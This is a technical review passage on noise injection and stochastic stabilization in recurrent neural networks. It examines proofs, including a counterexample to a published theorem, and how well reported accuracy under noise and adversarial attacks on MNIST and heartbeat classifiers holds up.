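Kobayashi and Murata (2025), in *Variational Adaptive Noise and Dropout towards Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, propose VAND, which treats the hidden state of a recurrent network as a random variable and learns a separate noise scale and dropout ratio for each unit. The derivation starts from a bound on the likelihood of the data. One term in this bound pulls the distribution of the hidden state toward a distribution that ignores the past. VAND replaces this term with a mixture of the two distributions, and sampling from the mixture amounts to randomly erasing entries of the previous hidden state. At test time, VAND sets the noise to zero and multiplies the previous hidden state by 1 − β, where β is the dropout ratio, instead of applying a random mask.

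The published equations add noise to the hidden state only when computing the output. The noise therefore penalizes the output's sensitivity to the current state, and the penalty involves no product of state Jacobians. Dropout, rather than the noise, weakens the recurrence.

Kobayashi and Murata tested VAND on a mobile robot that learned to wipe a whiteboard or keep turning a table from ten recorded demonstrations per task. They trained a two-layer LSTM with 20 random seeds for each method and deliberately used a high learning rate. VAND had the lowest prediction error on both tasks. Networks with constant noise, constant dropout, or neither failed to learn to imitate properly.

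The comparison does not isolate the benefit of adapting the noise, because the constant noise scale and dropout ratio were both 0.01, while the learned ones started at about 0.69 and 0.5. Constant noise at the larger level might have helped too. Learned noise is also likely to shrink during training, since a smaller scale lowers the average loss wherever the penalty is positive. However, the learned values differed between tasks and layers at the end of training, and they were larger in the first layer than in the second.

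Noise can also be stronger in some directions than in others. If its covariance matrix is Σ, the penalty for a single injection is ½tr(ΣΦᵀHΦ), which weights sensitivity in each direction by the noise variance in that direction. In pixel-by-pixel MNIST, the input at each step is one pixel value, so an error in that value enters the 128-dimensional state along the single direction D(t)U. Noise of equal strength in every direction has most of its variance in directions other than this one. Noise along D(t)U alone is, to first order, equivalent to noise on the pixel, which is the case Bishop analyzed.

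Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested directed noise in non-recurrent image classifiers. They recorded how attacks or image changes altered the activations of one layer, added Gaussian noise with the covariance of those changes at that layer, and retrained the later layers on clean images. They compared this noise with noise that kept only the variance of each unit and with equal noise in all units, holding the total variance constant. Under a strong gradient attack that moved pixels by up to 0.10, with noise in the second layer, accuracy was 54 per cent for the full covariance, 37 per cent for the variances alone, and 26 per cent for equal noise. In the first layer, however, keeping only the variances worked best.

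Noise shaped by one attack also helped against others, but noise shaped by one natural change, such as motion blur, rarely helped against another. Stronger noise lowered clean accuracy in every case. The experiment did not involve recurrence, so it does not show how the best noise directions would change as state Jacobians rotate and stretch the noise over hundreds of steps.

### The same penalty without random numbers

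The noise penalty is practical to compute directly in reservoir computing, which leaves a recurrent network's input and recurrent weights at their random initial values and trains only a linear output layer. *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics* (Wikner, Harvey and colleagues, 2022) uses this method to forecast a chaotic system, feeding each prediction back as the next input. Small errors can then grow until the forecast no longer resembles the system.

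Noise on the training inputs prevented this, and so did a deterministic substitute that they call Linearized Multi-Noise Training. It approximates the average effect of many small, independent noise sequences. The calculation is simple because the output is linear in the features of the reservoir. If a random deviation with covariance s²G reaches the features, the average of the loss ½‖Ws − u‖², with output weights W, features s and target u, increases by

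½s² tr(W G Wᵀ)

G is computed from the products of Jacobians that carry input noise to the features. Because the reservoir never changes, this has to be done only once for the training data, and trying another noise level only rescales G. With real noise, the reservoir would have to be run again for each new level. Wikner and colleagues report that this difference made tuning much faster, and that forecasts remained stable with both methods, apparently indefinitely. They caution that the usual explanation for why noise helps is only heuristic, because training uses true inputs while forecasting uses the network's own outputs.

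*Distinguishing indistinguishable attractors* (2026) uses a simpler variant for anomaly detection in real recordings. It adds independent noise to the collected reservoir states just before fitting the output layer. On average, this adds Ns²‖W‖² to the total squared error over N samples, where ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm. The fit already uses ridge regression, which includes a penalty of this form, so on average the noise acts like a larger ridge parameter. Because the noise never passes through the recurrence, it puts no extra penalty on the directions that the reservoir amplifies.

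When the recurrent weights are trainable, G changes after every update. For a classifier with ten classes, H has rank at most nine, so computing R exactly would take about nine backward passes per image, and training on it would also require second derivatives. The noisy method needs only one random vector per step. An explicit penalty takes less computation if it applies to the Jacobian of each step instead of the long products, but keeping the individual Jacobians small is a stricter requirement than keeping their products small. *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models* (2025) adds a Jacobian penalty to a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. Agents trained with the penalty earned higher rewards when noise or other changes corrupted their camera images.

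## Whether noise can itself stabilize the dynamics

Adding noise to an unstable system can make it stable. Lim and colleagues give this effect, called stochastic stabilization, as a further reason to expect robustness from noisy training, besides the penalty that noise adds to the loss. Mathematicians have studied the effect for decades. Appleby, Mao and Rodkina (2008), in *Stabilization and destabilization of nonlinear differential equations by noise*, credit Hasminskii with the pioneering work and Mao with a general theory in 1994. But to stabilize a system, the noise must act in the right direction, a condition missing from the theorem of Lim and colleagues, and be far stronger than the noise in their experiments.

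### Why typical differences shrink while their average square grows

Let ε now stand for the difference between two hidden states that receive the same inputs and the same noise. In one dimension, suppose that this difference grows at rate a and that the noise acts on it in proportion to its size:

dε = aε dt + sε dB

Over a short time, the noise multiplies ε by 1 + x, where x is random with mean zero and variance s²dt. Since log(1 + x) is approximately x − x²/2, the logarithm of ε loses s²dt/2 on average. Adding up the steps gives

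log|ε(t)| = log|ε(0)| + (a − s²/2)t + sB(t)

B(t) is typically about as large as √t, so over long times the term proportional to t dominates. The growth rate is therefore a − s²/2 with probability 1. With a = 0.1 and s = 1, a difference that would grow at rate 0.1 without noise shrinks at rate 0.4.

A game with coin flips has the same property. Suppose a number starts at 1 and each flip multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.5. The average factor is 1, but one rise and one fall together multiply the number by 0.75. After 50 of each, it has fallen to about 0.0000006. The average over all possible games is still 1, because a few games with many more rises than falls end with enormous numbers. These games dominate the average square even more, and it reaches about five billion.

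In the continuous equation, the average of ε² grows at rate 2a + s². Stronger noise therefore makes typical differences shrink faster but the mean square grow faster. Recent work on partial differential equations finds the same two effects. *Long-Time Stability Analysis for Stochastic Evolution Equations with Multiplicative Noise* (2026) gives the matching threshold for the noise level, which is the square root of twice the unstable growth rate. *Stability for the stochastic heat equation with multiplicative noise via finite-dimensional feedback* (2026) notes that such noise can destroy stability in mean square or create it along individual paths.

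The result also depends on whether the equation is given the Itô or the Stratonovich interpretation. In the Itô interpretation, which the Euler–Maruyama method follows, the state before each step sets the size of the noise. The Stratonovich interpretation treats the noise as the limit of smooth fluctuations, and the growth rate is then a at any noise level. Caraballo and Robinson (2003), in *Stabilisation of linear PDEs by Stratonovich noise*, explain that Itô noise is equivalent to Stratonovich noise plus steady damping at rate s²/2, and conclude that stabilization by Itô noise should be hardly more surprising than stabilization by ordinary damping.

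In the Lipschitz recurrent unit, the parameter γ already provides such damping and, unlike the noise, still acts at test time. Noise equal to 0.02 times the state damps typical differences as much as a γ of 0.0002, which is a fifth of the published value.

### The theorem for noisy recurrent networks

Theorem 3 of Lim and colleagues extends the one-dimensional result to the recurrence with the rate Ah + tanh(Wh + Ux + b). Let ΔS be the difference between the noise matrices of the two copies. The theorem assumes that its Frobenius norm always lies between σ₁‖ε‖ and σ₂‖ε‖. (These constants are not the noise levels s₁ and s₂.) For tanh, it then places the Lyapunov exponent Λ of the difference, with probability 1, in the range

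λ_min(A_sym) − σ₂² + σ₁²/2 ≤ Λ ≤ λ_max(A_sym) + ‖W‖ + σ₂²/2 − σ₁²

Without noise, the upper bound is the quantity g from case (a) of the Lipschitz unit's stability theorem. If σ₁ = σ₂ = s, noise lowers this bound by s²/2, as in one dimension.

The proof, in Supplement F of the paper, follows the squared length V = ‖ε‖². If Δ is the difference between the tanh terms, V changes at the average rate

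2εᵀAε + 2εᵀΔ + ‖ΔS‖²

where the last norm is the Frobenius norm. This is at most (2λ_max(A_sym) + 2‖W‖ + σ₂²)V. So far, noise only speeds up growth. The proof then passes to the logarithm of V, which subtracts a term for the random fluctuations of V, just as the logarithm did in one dimension. Halving the result gives the growth rate of ‖ε‖ itself, which is at most

λ_max(A_sym) + ‖W‖ + σ₂²/2 − ‖εᵀΔS‖²/‖ε‖⁴

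The proof requires the last term to be at least σ₁². But the theorem assumes a lower limit only on the total noise in all directions, and εᵀΔS measures only the noise along ε. That part can be zero even when the total meets the limit.

A two-dimensional system shows that this gap makes the theorem false as stated. Let R be a rotation by 90 degrees, and let

dε = aε dt + sRε dB

The total noise has size s‖ε‖, so σ₁ = σ₂ = s, and with A = aI and W = 0 the theorem gives a rate of a − s²/2. But the noise always acts at right angles to ε, so by Pythagoras each straight noise step lengthens ε, whichever way the step points. The squared length therefore grows deterministically at the rate 2a + s², and the exponent is exactly a + s²/2. With a = −0.1, the system is stable without noise, but adding noise with s = 1 raises the exponent to +0.4, whereas the theorem gives −0.6. Over ten units of time,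 the difference grows 55-fold instead of shrinking to 0.0025 of its size.

Appleby and colleagues had already used the same rotation to destabilize stable systems with an even number of dimensions. They prove that suitable noise can destabilize any stable system with two or more dimensions, but that noise which leaves the equilibrium in place cannot destabilize a one-dimensional system. In one dimension, noise can act only along the difference.

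Lim and colleagues use a linear system to check how tight their bounds are. In this system, one random motion multiplies every coordinate by the same factor, so the noise always points along ε and the gap does not appear.

A separate problem with the lower bound is that its proof assumes the tanh terms never pull two states together, while the theorem in the main text requires only that the activation function never decrease. The unit dh/dt = −0.1h + tanh(−5h) satisfies the theorem's condition but violates the proof's assumption. Without noise, the theorem gives this unit an exponent of at least −0.1, but differences near its resting point shrink at rate 5.1 (an exponent of −5.1).

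### The condition that repairs the upper bound

Mao's stability theorem, which the proof relies on, does require a lower limit on the noise along ε. The corrected assumption is that, for some constant κ and every nonzero difference,

‖εᵀΔS‖ ≥ κ‖ε‖²

The upper bound then holds with κ in place of σ₁:

Λ ≤ λ_max(A_sym) + ‖W‖ + σ₂²/2 − κ²

Noise lowers this bound only if κ² is more than half of σ₂². More generally, noise of total strength s with a fraction p of its variance along ε changes the instantaneous growth rate by s²(½ − p). This change is −s²/2 for fully aligned noise, zero when half the variance is aligned, and +s²/2 for the rotation, which has p = 0. Appleby and colleagues' conditions for stabilization and destabilization are also separated at p = ½.

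The noise in the Noisy RNN is mostly not aligned well enough with the difference between two states, ε, to stabilize the dynamics. Each unit receives its own random number, which the multiplicative part of the noise scales by that unit's rate of change. If the two states differ by similar amounts in all 128 units, and their rates of change do too, only 1/128 of the noise variance lies along ε, so the noise makes the difference grow slightly faster. If one unit eventually accounts for nearly all of the difference, the noise becomes aligned with ε and can shrink it, but a recurrence that keeps mixing its units makes this less likely.

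Random rotation can sometimes help stability by moving a state out of growing directions and into shrinking ones. In the Stratonovich interpretation, the rotation itself preserves the state's length. Caraballo and Robinson give an example in which one component grows at rate 1 and another shrinks at rate 2. As the rotational noise becomes stronger, the overall growth rate approaches the average of 1 and −2, which is −0.5. They cite a theorem by Arnold and colleagues that noise can stabilize a linear system in this way exactly when the sum of its growth rates is negative. In the Itô interpretation, the same rotation would also add s²/2 to the growth rate.

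### Neural stochastic differential equations

Lim and colleagues took the idea of stabilizing the dynamics with noise from work on image classifiers. A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) replaces a stack of layers with a hidden state that changes continuously with depth. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) added noise to this equation in *Neural SDE*, making it a stochastic differential equation.

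They introduce the effect with the one-dimensional equation for a = 1. The exponent in their printed solution contains 1 − σ², which should be 1 − σ²/2, so stability begins at a noise level σ of about 1.41, not 1. Their simulation uses σ = 2.8, well above both values, and averages several runs. The true average would still grow like e^t because the noise has mean zero. But by t = 5, the runs that account for this growth are those in which the random motion is more than six standard deviations from its mean, so an ordinary simulation misses them.

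The result for the full network uses Mao's condition correctly. If the rate of change has Lipschitz constant L and the noise is σ times the state, with one random motion shared by all units, then differences between two states grow at a rate of at most L − σ²/2, so they shrink whenever σ² > 2L. The alignment condition always holds because shared noise changes the difference between two states only along the direction of that difference.

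This kind of stability has a drawback for a classifier. A neural ODE receives the image only as its starting state, and the stability result applies to any two starting states. Given enough depth, noise strong enough to erase the difference between an image and its attacked copy therefore also erases the difference between a picture of a cat and a picture of a truck. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that very large noise would remove all useful features, so their networks can't use noise as strong as that in the one-dimensional example.

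Their experiments accordingly used moderate noise. One variant, which they call dropout noise, is proportional to the rate of change, like the multiplicative noise in the Noisy RNN. They trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with blur, fog and other defects:

| Network | Clean images | Mildest corruption | Most severe corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 81.63% | 75.89% | 53.02% |
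| Dropout noise in training only | 83.60% | 77.02% | 53.81% |
| Dropout noise in training and testing | 84.55% | 79.07% | 55.99% |

As corruption becomes more severe, the advantage from noise stays near three percentage points if the noise remains on during testing, and falls from 2.0 to 0.8 points if it is turned off. The advantage should grow with severity if noise worked mainly by damping perturbations, so this pattern looks more like a general gain in accuracy. Part of that gain comes from averaging several noisy runs per image. At all five severity levels of corrupted Tiny-ImageNet images, networks trained with noise but tested without it did worse than networks that never used noise.

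The results under adversarial attack are more consistent with noise stabilizing the dynamics. Noisy networks kept more of their accuracy under PGD attacks, and in one CIFAR-10 example, the difference between the hidden states for an image and its attacked copy grew more slowly with dropout noise. But dropout noise protected better than noise proportional to the state, which is the only one of the two that the stability result covers.

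Oganesyan, Volokhova and Vetrov (2020), in *Stochasticity in Neural ODEs*, found that noise improved ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, but the gain became negligible when both the noisy and noiseless networks were trained on augmented images. Their comparison does not show whether the advantage under attack would disappear too.

Later work still requires strong noise. *Stable Neural Stochastic Differential Equations in Analyzing Irregular Time Series Data* (2024) proves that a model with noise proportional to the state is robust to perturbed inputs, again if the squared noise level exceeds twice a Lipschitz constant and the time span is long enough. *Deterministic versus stochastic dynamical classifiers* (2024) trains a classifier with noise that fades as the state approaches one of several built-in resting points. This noise can be strong before the network settles,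 with an amplitude of 1.0 in one MNIST example, without disturbing its final state.

### Can stabilization explain the measured robustness?

The noise in the experiments of Lim and colleagues was too weak and of the wrong kind to stabilize the dynamics much. When two copies of the network receive the same additive noise, it cancels in the difference between their states. Lim and colleagues point out that additive noise can still change the exponent indirectly, by moving the state to places where tanh has a different slope, but this effect is small here. Over an image, the stronger additive noise builds up to a standard deviation of 0.14 in the argument of tanh. If the argument fluctuates around zero by that much, the average slope falls from 1 to 0.98.

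The multiplicative levels were 0.02 for digits and 0.03 for heartbeat recordings. In a one-dimensional network with rate of change aε, noise proportional to that rate gives

dε = aε dt + s₂aε dB

and a growth rate of a − s₂²a²/2. For a = 1 and s₂ = 0.02, the noise lowers the rate from 1 to 0.9998. It would make the network stable only if a exceeded 5,000.

For the 128-unit digit network, the initial norms of A and W are each about 0.71 by the larger estimate. At that size, multiplicative noise would shrink a difference by only about 0.3 per cent over an image, even if all the noise pointed along ε. Training can enlarge the matrices, but their combined norm would have to reach about 21 before perfectly aligned noise could halve a difference.

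The noise is also off at test time, when the experiments measure robustness. A one-dimensional network with a = 0.1 and s = 1 is stable only while the noise acts on it. Over the 7.84 time units an image takes, a typical difference shrinks to about 4 per cent of its original size with noise, but more than doubles without it.

The best reply is that noise guides training toward weights that are stable without it. The one-dimensional equation makes this plausible because noise increases the mean square of the difference. Training minimizes an average loss, and a squared loss depends on the average squared error, including the rare runs in which the difference becomes very large. To stop the mean square from growing, training has to push a below −s²/2. A network with such an a is stable with the noise on and remains stable when it is switched off. In stochastic stabilization, by contrast, the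 weights can stay unstable because the noise compensates for them.

At a multiplicative noise level of 0.02, this pressure on the weights is as weak as the stabilization itself. Additive noise can put more pressure on the weights through its penalty on the loss, because the noise doesn't cancel between a noisy state and the target. The reply therefore depends on that penalty and doesn't need Theorem 3.

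Lim and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that noise can itself stabilize the dynamics. They plot how the loss changes as the weights vary, and it changes more smoothly for a network trained with noise than for one trained without. A more direct test would be to train networks with and without noise, keeping everything else the same, and compare their Lyapunov exponents with the noise turned off.

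## Accuracy under noise and attack

The main evidence that these methods preserve accuracy on perturbed inputs comes from two 2021 conference papers. Erichson and colleagues tested the Lipschitz RNN and two related units under attack. Lim and colleagues then compared the Lipschitz RNN with a version trained using hidden-state noise. Both groups trained their models on clean inputs and perturbed only the test inputs.

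### The Lipschitz unit under seven-step attacks

Erichson and colleagues fed each MNIST image to the networks eight pixels at a time, so each image took 98 steps instead of 784. They chose this easier version so that all the networks would reach roughly the same training loss. They compared the Lipschitz RNN with the antisymmetric RNN and with a neural ODE RNN, dh/dt = tanh(Wh + Ux + b), which has no linear term and places no restriction on W.

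The attacks used the networks' weights and ran for seven iterations. PGD moved each pixel by up to 0.01 per iteration. The paper gives no separate limit on the total change, but seven such steps can move a pixel by at most 0.07. The other attack, DeepFool, treats the classifier as linear around the current input, moves the input to the nearest estimated decision boundary, and repeats this until the prediction changes. One version measures distance by Euclidean length, the other by the largest change to any pixel.

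| Measure | Lipschitz RNN | Antisymmetric RNN | Neural ODE RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 93.0% | 84.7% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy under DeepFool, Euclidean length | 89.2% | 83.4% | 69.6% |
| Accuracy under DeepFool, largest change | 54.1% | 44.3% | 44.5% |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Hessian trace | 3.1 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Hessian condition number | 23.2 | 35.5 | 37.6 |

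Under PGD, the Lipschitz RNN misclassified 7.0 per cent of the images, compared with 11.5 per cent for the neural ODE network and 15.3 per cent for the antisymmetric network. The Lipschitz RNN did best under every attack, but the order of the other two varied. Under Euclidean DeepFool, the antisymmetric network did better than the neural ODE network by almost 14 percentage points.

The DeepFool scores are hard to interpret on their own because the paper does not report how large the changes to the images were. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image, and with enough iterations and no limit on the size of the change, it would succeed on nearly every image. The score of 54.1 per cent therefore depends on where the search had to stop.

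The last three rows describe the Hessian of the loss with respect to the trained weights. If every weight receives an independent random error with standard deviation s, the loss at a minimum rises on average by ½s² times the Hessian's trace. For s = 0.1, that is about 0.016 for the Lipschitz RNN and 0.024 for the other two. This is direct evidence of tolerance to weight errors, such as rounding, but only indirect evidence of tolerance to input errors. The curvature also depends on how the weights are parameterized. Writing U as ten times a trained matrix multiplies the curvature with respect to that matrix by 100 but leaves predictions unchanged.

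The condition number, which the paper defines as the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, is inconsistent with the reported largest eigenvalue and trace of the Hessian. For the Lipschitz RNN, it implies a smallest eigenvalue of 0.14/23.2, or about 0.006. With a trace of 3.1, there can then be at most about 500 eigenvalues. But the Hessian has one eigenvalue per weight, and even the paper's 64-unit digit network has about 9,000 weights. The published condition number probably leaves out most of the eigenvalues.

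Erichson and colleagues also tested white noise and salt-and-pepper noise, and found the Lipschitz RNN less sensitive to both than the neural ODE and antisymmetric networks. Their ablation study varies the linear term and β separately but measures only clean accuracy, so it does not show which part of the design provides the robustness.

### All 784 pixels, with and without hidden-state noise

Lim and colleagues used the full 784-step task, gave every network 128 units and averaged the results over ten random seeds. They also included the exponential RNN, which has an orthogonal recurrent matrix, and the coupled-oscillator RNN (coRNN), in which each unit behaves like a damped oscillator driven by the input and the other units. According to the survey *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024), the input to such a network generates superimposed waves controlled by trained parameters.

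For ordered pixels, the percentages of correct predictions were:

| Network | Clean | White noise 0.1 | White noise 0.2 | White noise 0.3 | Salt-and-pepper 0.1 | FGSM 0.05 | FGSM 0.1 | FGSM 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisymmetric RNN | 97.5 | 45.7 | 22.3 | 17.0 | 42.6 | 24.7 | 11.4 | 10.2 |
| Exponential RNN | 96.7 | 86.7 | 58.1 | 33.3 | 43.4 | 59.3 | 19.7 | 14.3 |
| Coupled-oscillator RNN | 99.1 | 96.6 | 61.9 | 32.1 | 58.9 | 85.5 | 55.9 | 35.1 |
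| Lipschitz RNN | 99.2 | 98.4 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 73.5 | 85.7 | 58.9 | 37.1 |
| Noisy RNN, additive noise 0.02 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 88.4 | 62.9 | 78.7 | 94.3 | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Noisy RNN, additive noise 0.05 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 92.2 | 73.5 | 85.5 | 95.5 | 86.8 | 70.6 |

At the strongest white noise, the error rate was 52.9 per cent for the Lipschitz RNN and 26.5 per cent for the Noisy RNN with more noise. Under FGSM at 0.1, the rates were 41.1 and 13.2 per cent. The Noisy RNN's clean accuracy was 0.1 percentage points lower, or ten of the 10,000 test images. This gap is smaller than the variation between random seeds, since the ten Lipschitz RNNs that Erichson and colleagues trained on this task with the Euler method scored between 99.0 and 99.4 per cent.

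Salt-and-pepper noise reduced accuracy about as much as white noise of the same Euclidean length. Most pixels in a digit are close to black or white, so only about half of the 78 pixels affected at α = 0.1 change much. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing 39 pixels by 1 gives a length of √39, or about 6.2. White noise has a length of about 5.6 at a standard deviation of 0.2 and 8.4 at 0.3. For every network except the antisymmetric one, accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise at α = 0.1 falls between the accuracies at those two white-noise levels.

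The antisymmetric network was more sensitive to small errors in every pixel than to large errors in a few. It scored 77.1 per cent at α = 0.03 but only 45.7 per cent under white noise of 0.1, although the two perturbations have similar Euclidean norms. Tanh flattens out for large inputs, so a single extreme pixel can have only a limited effect on the state, whereas white noise adds an error at all 784 steps.

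### Heartbeats

Lim and colleagues repeated the comparison on electrocardiogram recordings, where the task was to distinguish normal from abnormal heartbeats of a patient with severe congestive heart failure. Each heartbeat was a sequence of 140 measurements, with 500 sequences for training, 500 for validation and 4,000 for testing. Besides additive white noise, they tested multiplicative noise, which multiplies each measurement by a random number with mean 1.

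| Network | Clean | White noise 0.8 | White noise 1.2 | Multiplicative noise 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisymmetric RNN | 97.1% | 91.6% | 77.0% | 91.2% |
| Exponential RNN | 97.4% | 86.4% | 76.7% | 81.3% |
| Coupled-oscillator RNN | 97.5% | 92.9% | 87.2% | 78.4% |
| Lipschitz RNN | 97.7% | 95.1% | 88.9% | 95.6% |
| Noisy RNN | 97.7% | 96.3% | 92.6% | 96.5% |

The Noisy RNN's advantage is much smaller on heartbeats than on digits. At the strongest white noise, its accuracy is 3.7 percentage points higher than the Lipschitz RNN's, a difference of 148 heartbeats. At a level of 0.4, the difference is 0.1 points, or four heartbeats. The task also seems to require little detail from the signal. At a multiplicative noise level of 1.2, the random factor is negative for about a fifth of the measurements and flips their sign, yet the Lipschitz RNN still classifies 95.6 per cent of the heartbeats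 correctly.

The heartbeat test did not include adversarial attacks. It also used recordings from only one patient, so it is weak evidence of how well a classifier would work with other patients or other equipment.

### How much of the gain comes from the noise

The coupled-oscillator RNN resists FGSM about as well as the Lipschitz RNN. It scored 85.5 per cent to the Lipschitz RNN's 85.7 at a perturbation size of 0.05, and 55.9 to 58.9 at 0.1. The Lipschitz RNN has a clearer advantage under random noise on digits, where it leads by 17 points at a noise level of 0.2 and by 15 at 0.3. It also leads by 17 points under multiplicative noise on heartbeats, where the coupled-oscillator RNN came last.

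The Noisy RNN with more noise scored 28 points higher than the Lipschitz RNN under FGSM at 0.1 and 26 points higher under white noise of 0.3, but the two networks may have differed in more than the noise. Lim and colleagues write that they trained each model with its prescribed settings. Erichson and colleagues list a step size of 0.03 for the Lipschitz RNN on digits, while the noisy networks used 0.01. If the Lipschitz RNN kept its published step size, each image lasted 23.5 units of time in that network and 7.84 in the noisy ones.

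A shorter duration leaves less time for errors to grow. With a growth-rate bound of g = 0.1, an error of at most ε at every step can move the final state by about 95·‖U‖·ε over the longer duration and 12·‖U‖·ε over the shorter one. Training can offset much of this difference by enlarging the weights, so the step size may have contributed to the result but doesn't necessarily explain it.

Comparing the two noisy networks avoids this problem because they have the same step size and multiplicative noise. Raising the additive noise from 0.02 to 0.05 increased accuracy from 62.9 to 73.5 per cent under white noise of 0.3, and from 79.6 to 86.8 per cent under FGSM at 0.1. This is the best evidence in the study that the noise itself helps.

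Lim and colleagues chose these noise levels because they appeared to give a good trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In the digit experiments, the other networks kept their prescribed settings, which their designers had presumably tuned for clean accuracy. A Lipschitz RNN with a larger γ might also have been more robust, with some loss of memory. The exponential RNN was at a further disadvantage because it had only 128 units. It reached 96.7 per cent on clean digits, compared with 98.4 per cent in the published result, which used 360 units.

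### Noise and attacks of the same size

The Lipschitz RNN scored 98.4 per cent under white noise of 0.1 and 58.9 per cent under FGSM at 0.1. If the FGSM limit applies to each pixel, both perturbations have a Euclidean length of about 2.8. As in the scalar network, however, only FGSM pushes every pixel in the harmful direction.

Let the margin be the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and let w be the gradient of the margin with respect to the 784 pixels. For small changes, white noise with standard deviation σ alters the margin by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. FGSM lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of w. If the entries of w are roughly Gaussian, that sum is about 22‖w‖. White noise with σ = 0.1 would then have to change the margin by 22 standard deviations to lower it as much as FGSM with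 ε = 0.1, which never happens in practice.

Lim and colleagues write the limit as ‖ΔX‖ ≤ r without naming the norm, but the scores suggest that it applies per pixel. If r limited Euclidean length, an attack of length 0.1 could lower the lead by at most 0.1·‖w‖. The attack fooled the Lipschitz RNN on about 40 per cent of the images. On each of those images, white noise of 0.1 would overturn the lead at least 16 per cent of the time, giving an overall error rate above 6 per cent. The actual error rate with this noise was 1.6 per cent.

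The linear approximation breaks down for stronger noise. An image that is still classified correctly under FGSM at 0.1 should have a lead of at least 2.2·‖w‖, which is more than seven standard deviations of white noise at 0.3. Accuracy at that noise level should therefore be at least 58.9 per cent, but it was 47.1. The coupled-oscillator RNN and both noisy networks were also less accurate under white noise of 0.3 than under FGSM at 0.1.

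One likely reason is that a digit's background is uniformly black. Noise in hundreds of background pixels can push the hidden state into regions it never reached in training, where the gradient at the clean image no longer describes how the network behaves. FGSM relies on that gradient, so an attack that recomputes the gradient at each step could probably find considerably more harmful changes of the same size.

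### What a stronger attack would involve

A stronger attack can only lower the scores in the table. If an attacker runs PGD from several starting points, adds the FGSM result and keeps the most damaging candidate for each input, accuracy cannot be higher than under FGSM with the same perturbation limit. The Noisy RNN's 86.8 per cent is therefore an upper bound on its accuracy against the best attack at 0.1, and nobody has published how much lower the true accuracy is.

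Seven iterations are also few by later standards. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) uses 100 iterations of PGD to compare an image network that cannot expand distances with an ordinary one, and computes the attacks separately for each network's weights.

Measured robustness depends heavily on the changes an attacker may make and the methods it uses, so researchers commonly compare defences using AutoAttack, as *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes. AutoAttack combines four attacks, three that use gradients and one that uses only the network's output scores, and has no parameters to tune. Even two iterative attacks can give different results. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (2024), one adversarially trained network was up to 6.5 per cent accurate on small colour images under ten-step PGD, but only 4.1 per cent accurate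 under AutoAttack.

An attack that does not use gradients is a useful check on the Noisy RNN in particular. As a classifier becomes more confident, the gradient of its loss shrinks, and in extreme cases the computer rounds it to zero. FGSM and PGD then leave the pixels unchanged even if a harmful change exists. Training with hidden-state noise can encourage such confidence, since the noise penalty also shrinks as the correct class's score rises above the others. However, the Noisy RNN adds no noise at test time, so it avoids another problem of noise-based defences, random gradients that an attacker needs to average.

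Another simple check is to raise the attack limit until each pixel can take any value. A sound attack should then reduce accuracy to nearly zero. If it does not, the attack is failing for some reason other than the network's robustness. Lim and colleagues stop their tests at a limit of 0.15, where the Noisy RNN still scores 70.6 per cent.

All these attacks require knowing the whole sequence before changing its first element. An attacker interfering with a live signal has to choose each change as the input arrives. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) treats this as a control problem and computes the perturbation step by step. Its example is a standard recurrent network with 56 hidden units that reads MNIST images row by row and classifies 96 per cent of clean images correctly. Changes of at most 0.07 per pixel were enough to make it misclassify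 digits.

*RNN-Guard* (2023) argues for proofs over tests because a stronger attack can defeat a defence supported only by experiments. For the Noisy RNN, however, the available proof covers much smaller perturbations than the experiments test. Even if C and all the Jacobian norms in Lim and colleagues' theorem equal 1, the certified radius is at most 0.18, while an FGSM perturbation of 0.1 per pixel has a length of 2.8.

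### The missing comparisons

Neither study compares its method with adversarial training, which *Does Order Matter* describes as the most widely used defence. At each step, adversarial training computes an attack on the current network and trains it on the attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues used it on MNIST with a limit of 0.3 per pixel, and their best network kept more than 89 per cent accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried. That network was convolutional and saw the whole image at once, so its score is not a fair target for a network that reads one pixel at a time. But the attacks were iterative, and their limit was twice the largest that Lim and colleagues tested.

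Preble and colleagues found that adversarial training made non-recurrent image classifiers more robust to attacks than their directed hidden-layer noise did. The advantage of adversarial training shrank as they reduced the share of attacked images in the training data. The hidden-layer noise worked better against strong attacks than Gaussian noise on the input images.

The other obvious comparison for the Noisy RNN is a model trained with noise on the input, especially since white noise on the input was one of the main tests. A pixel error enters the state in only one direction, D(t)U. Along that direction, additive hidden noise of 0.05 is as strong as pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.5/‖D(t)U‖. If ‖D(t)U‖ is 5, the hidden noise is equivalent to pixel noise of 0.1 plus equally strong noise in the 127 other directions. Training the same Lipschitz RNN on pixels with noise of 0.1 would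 show whether the noise in those other directions helps.

A recent result suggests that simple changes to the training data are a competitive defence for time-series classifiers. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) presents five defences based on data augmentation, which trains a classifier on altered copies of its data. Each increased computation by at most 14 per cent. An ensemble of all five defended better than adversarial training with PGD and also improved ordinary generalization.

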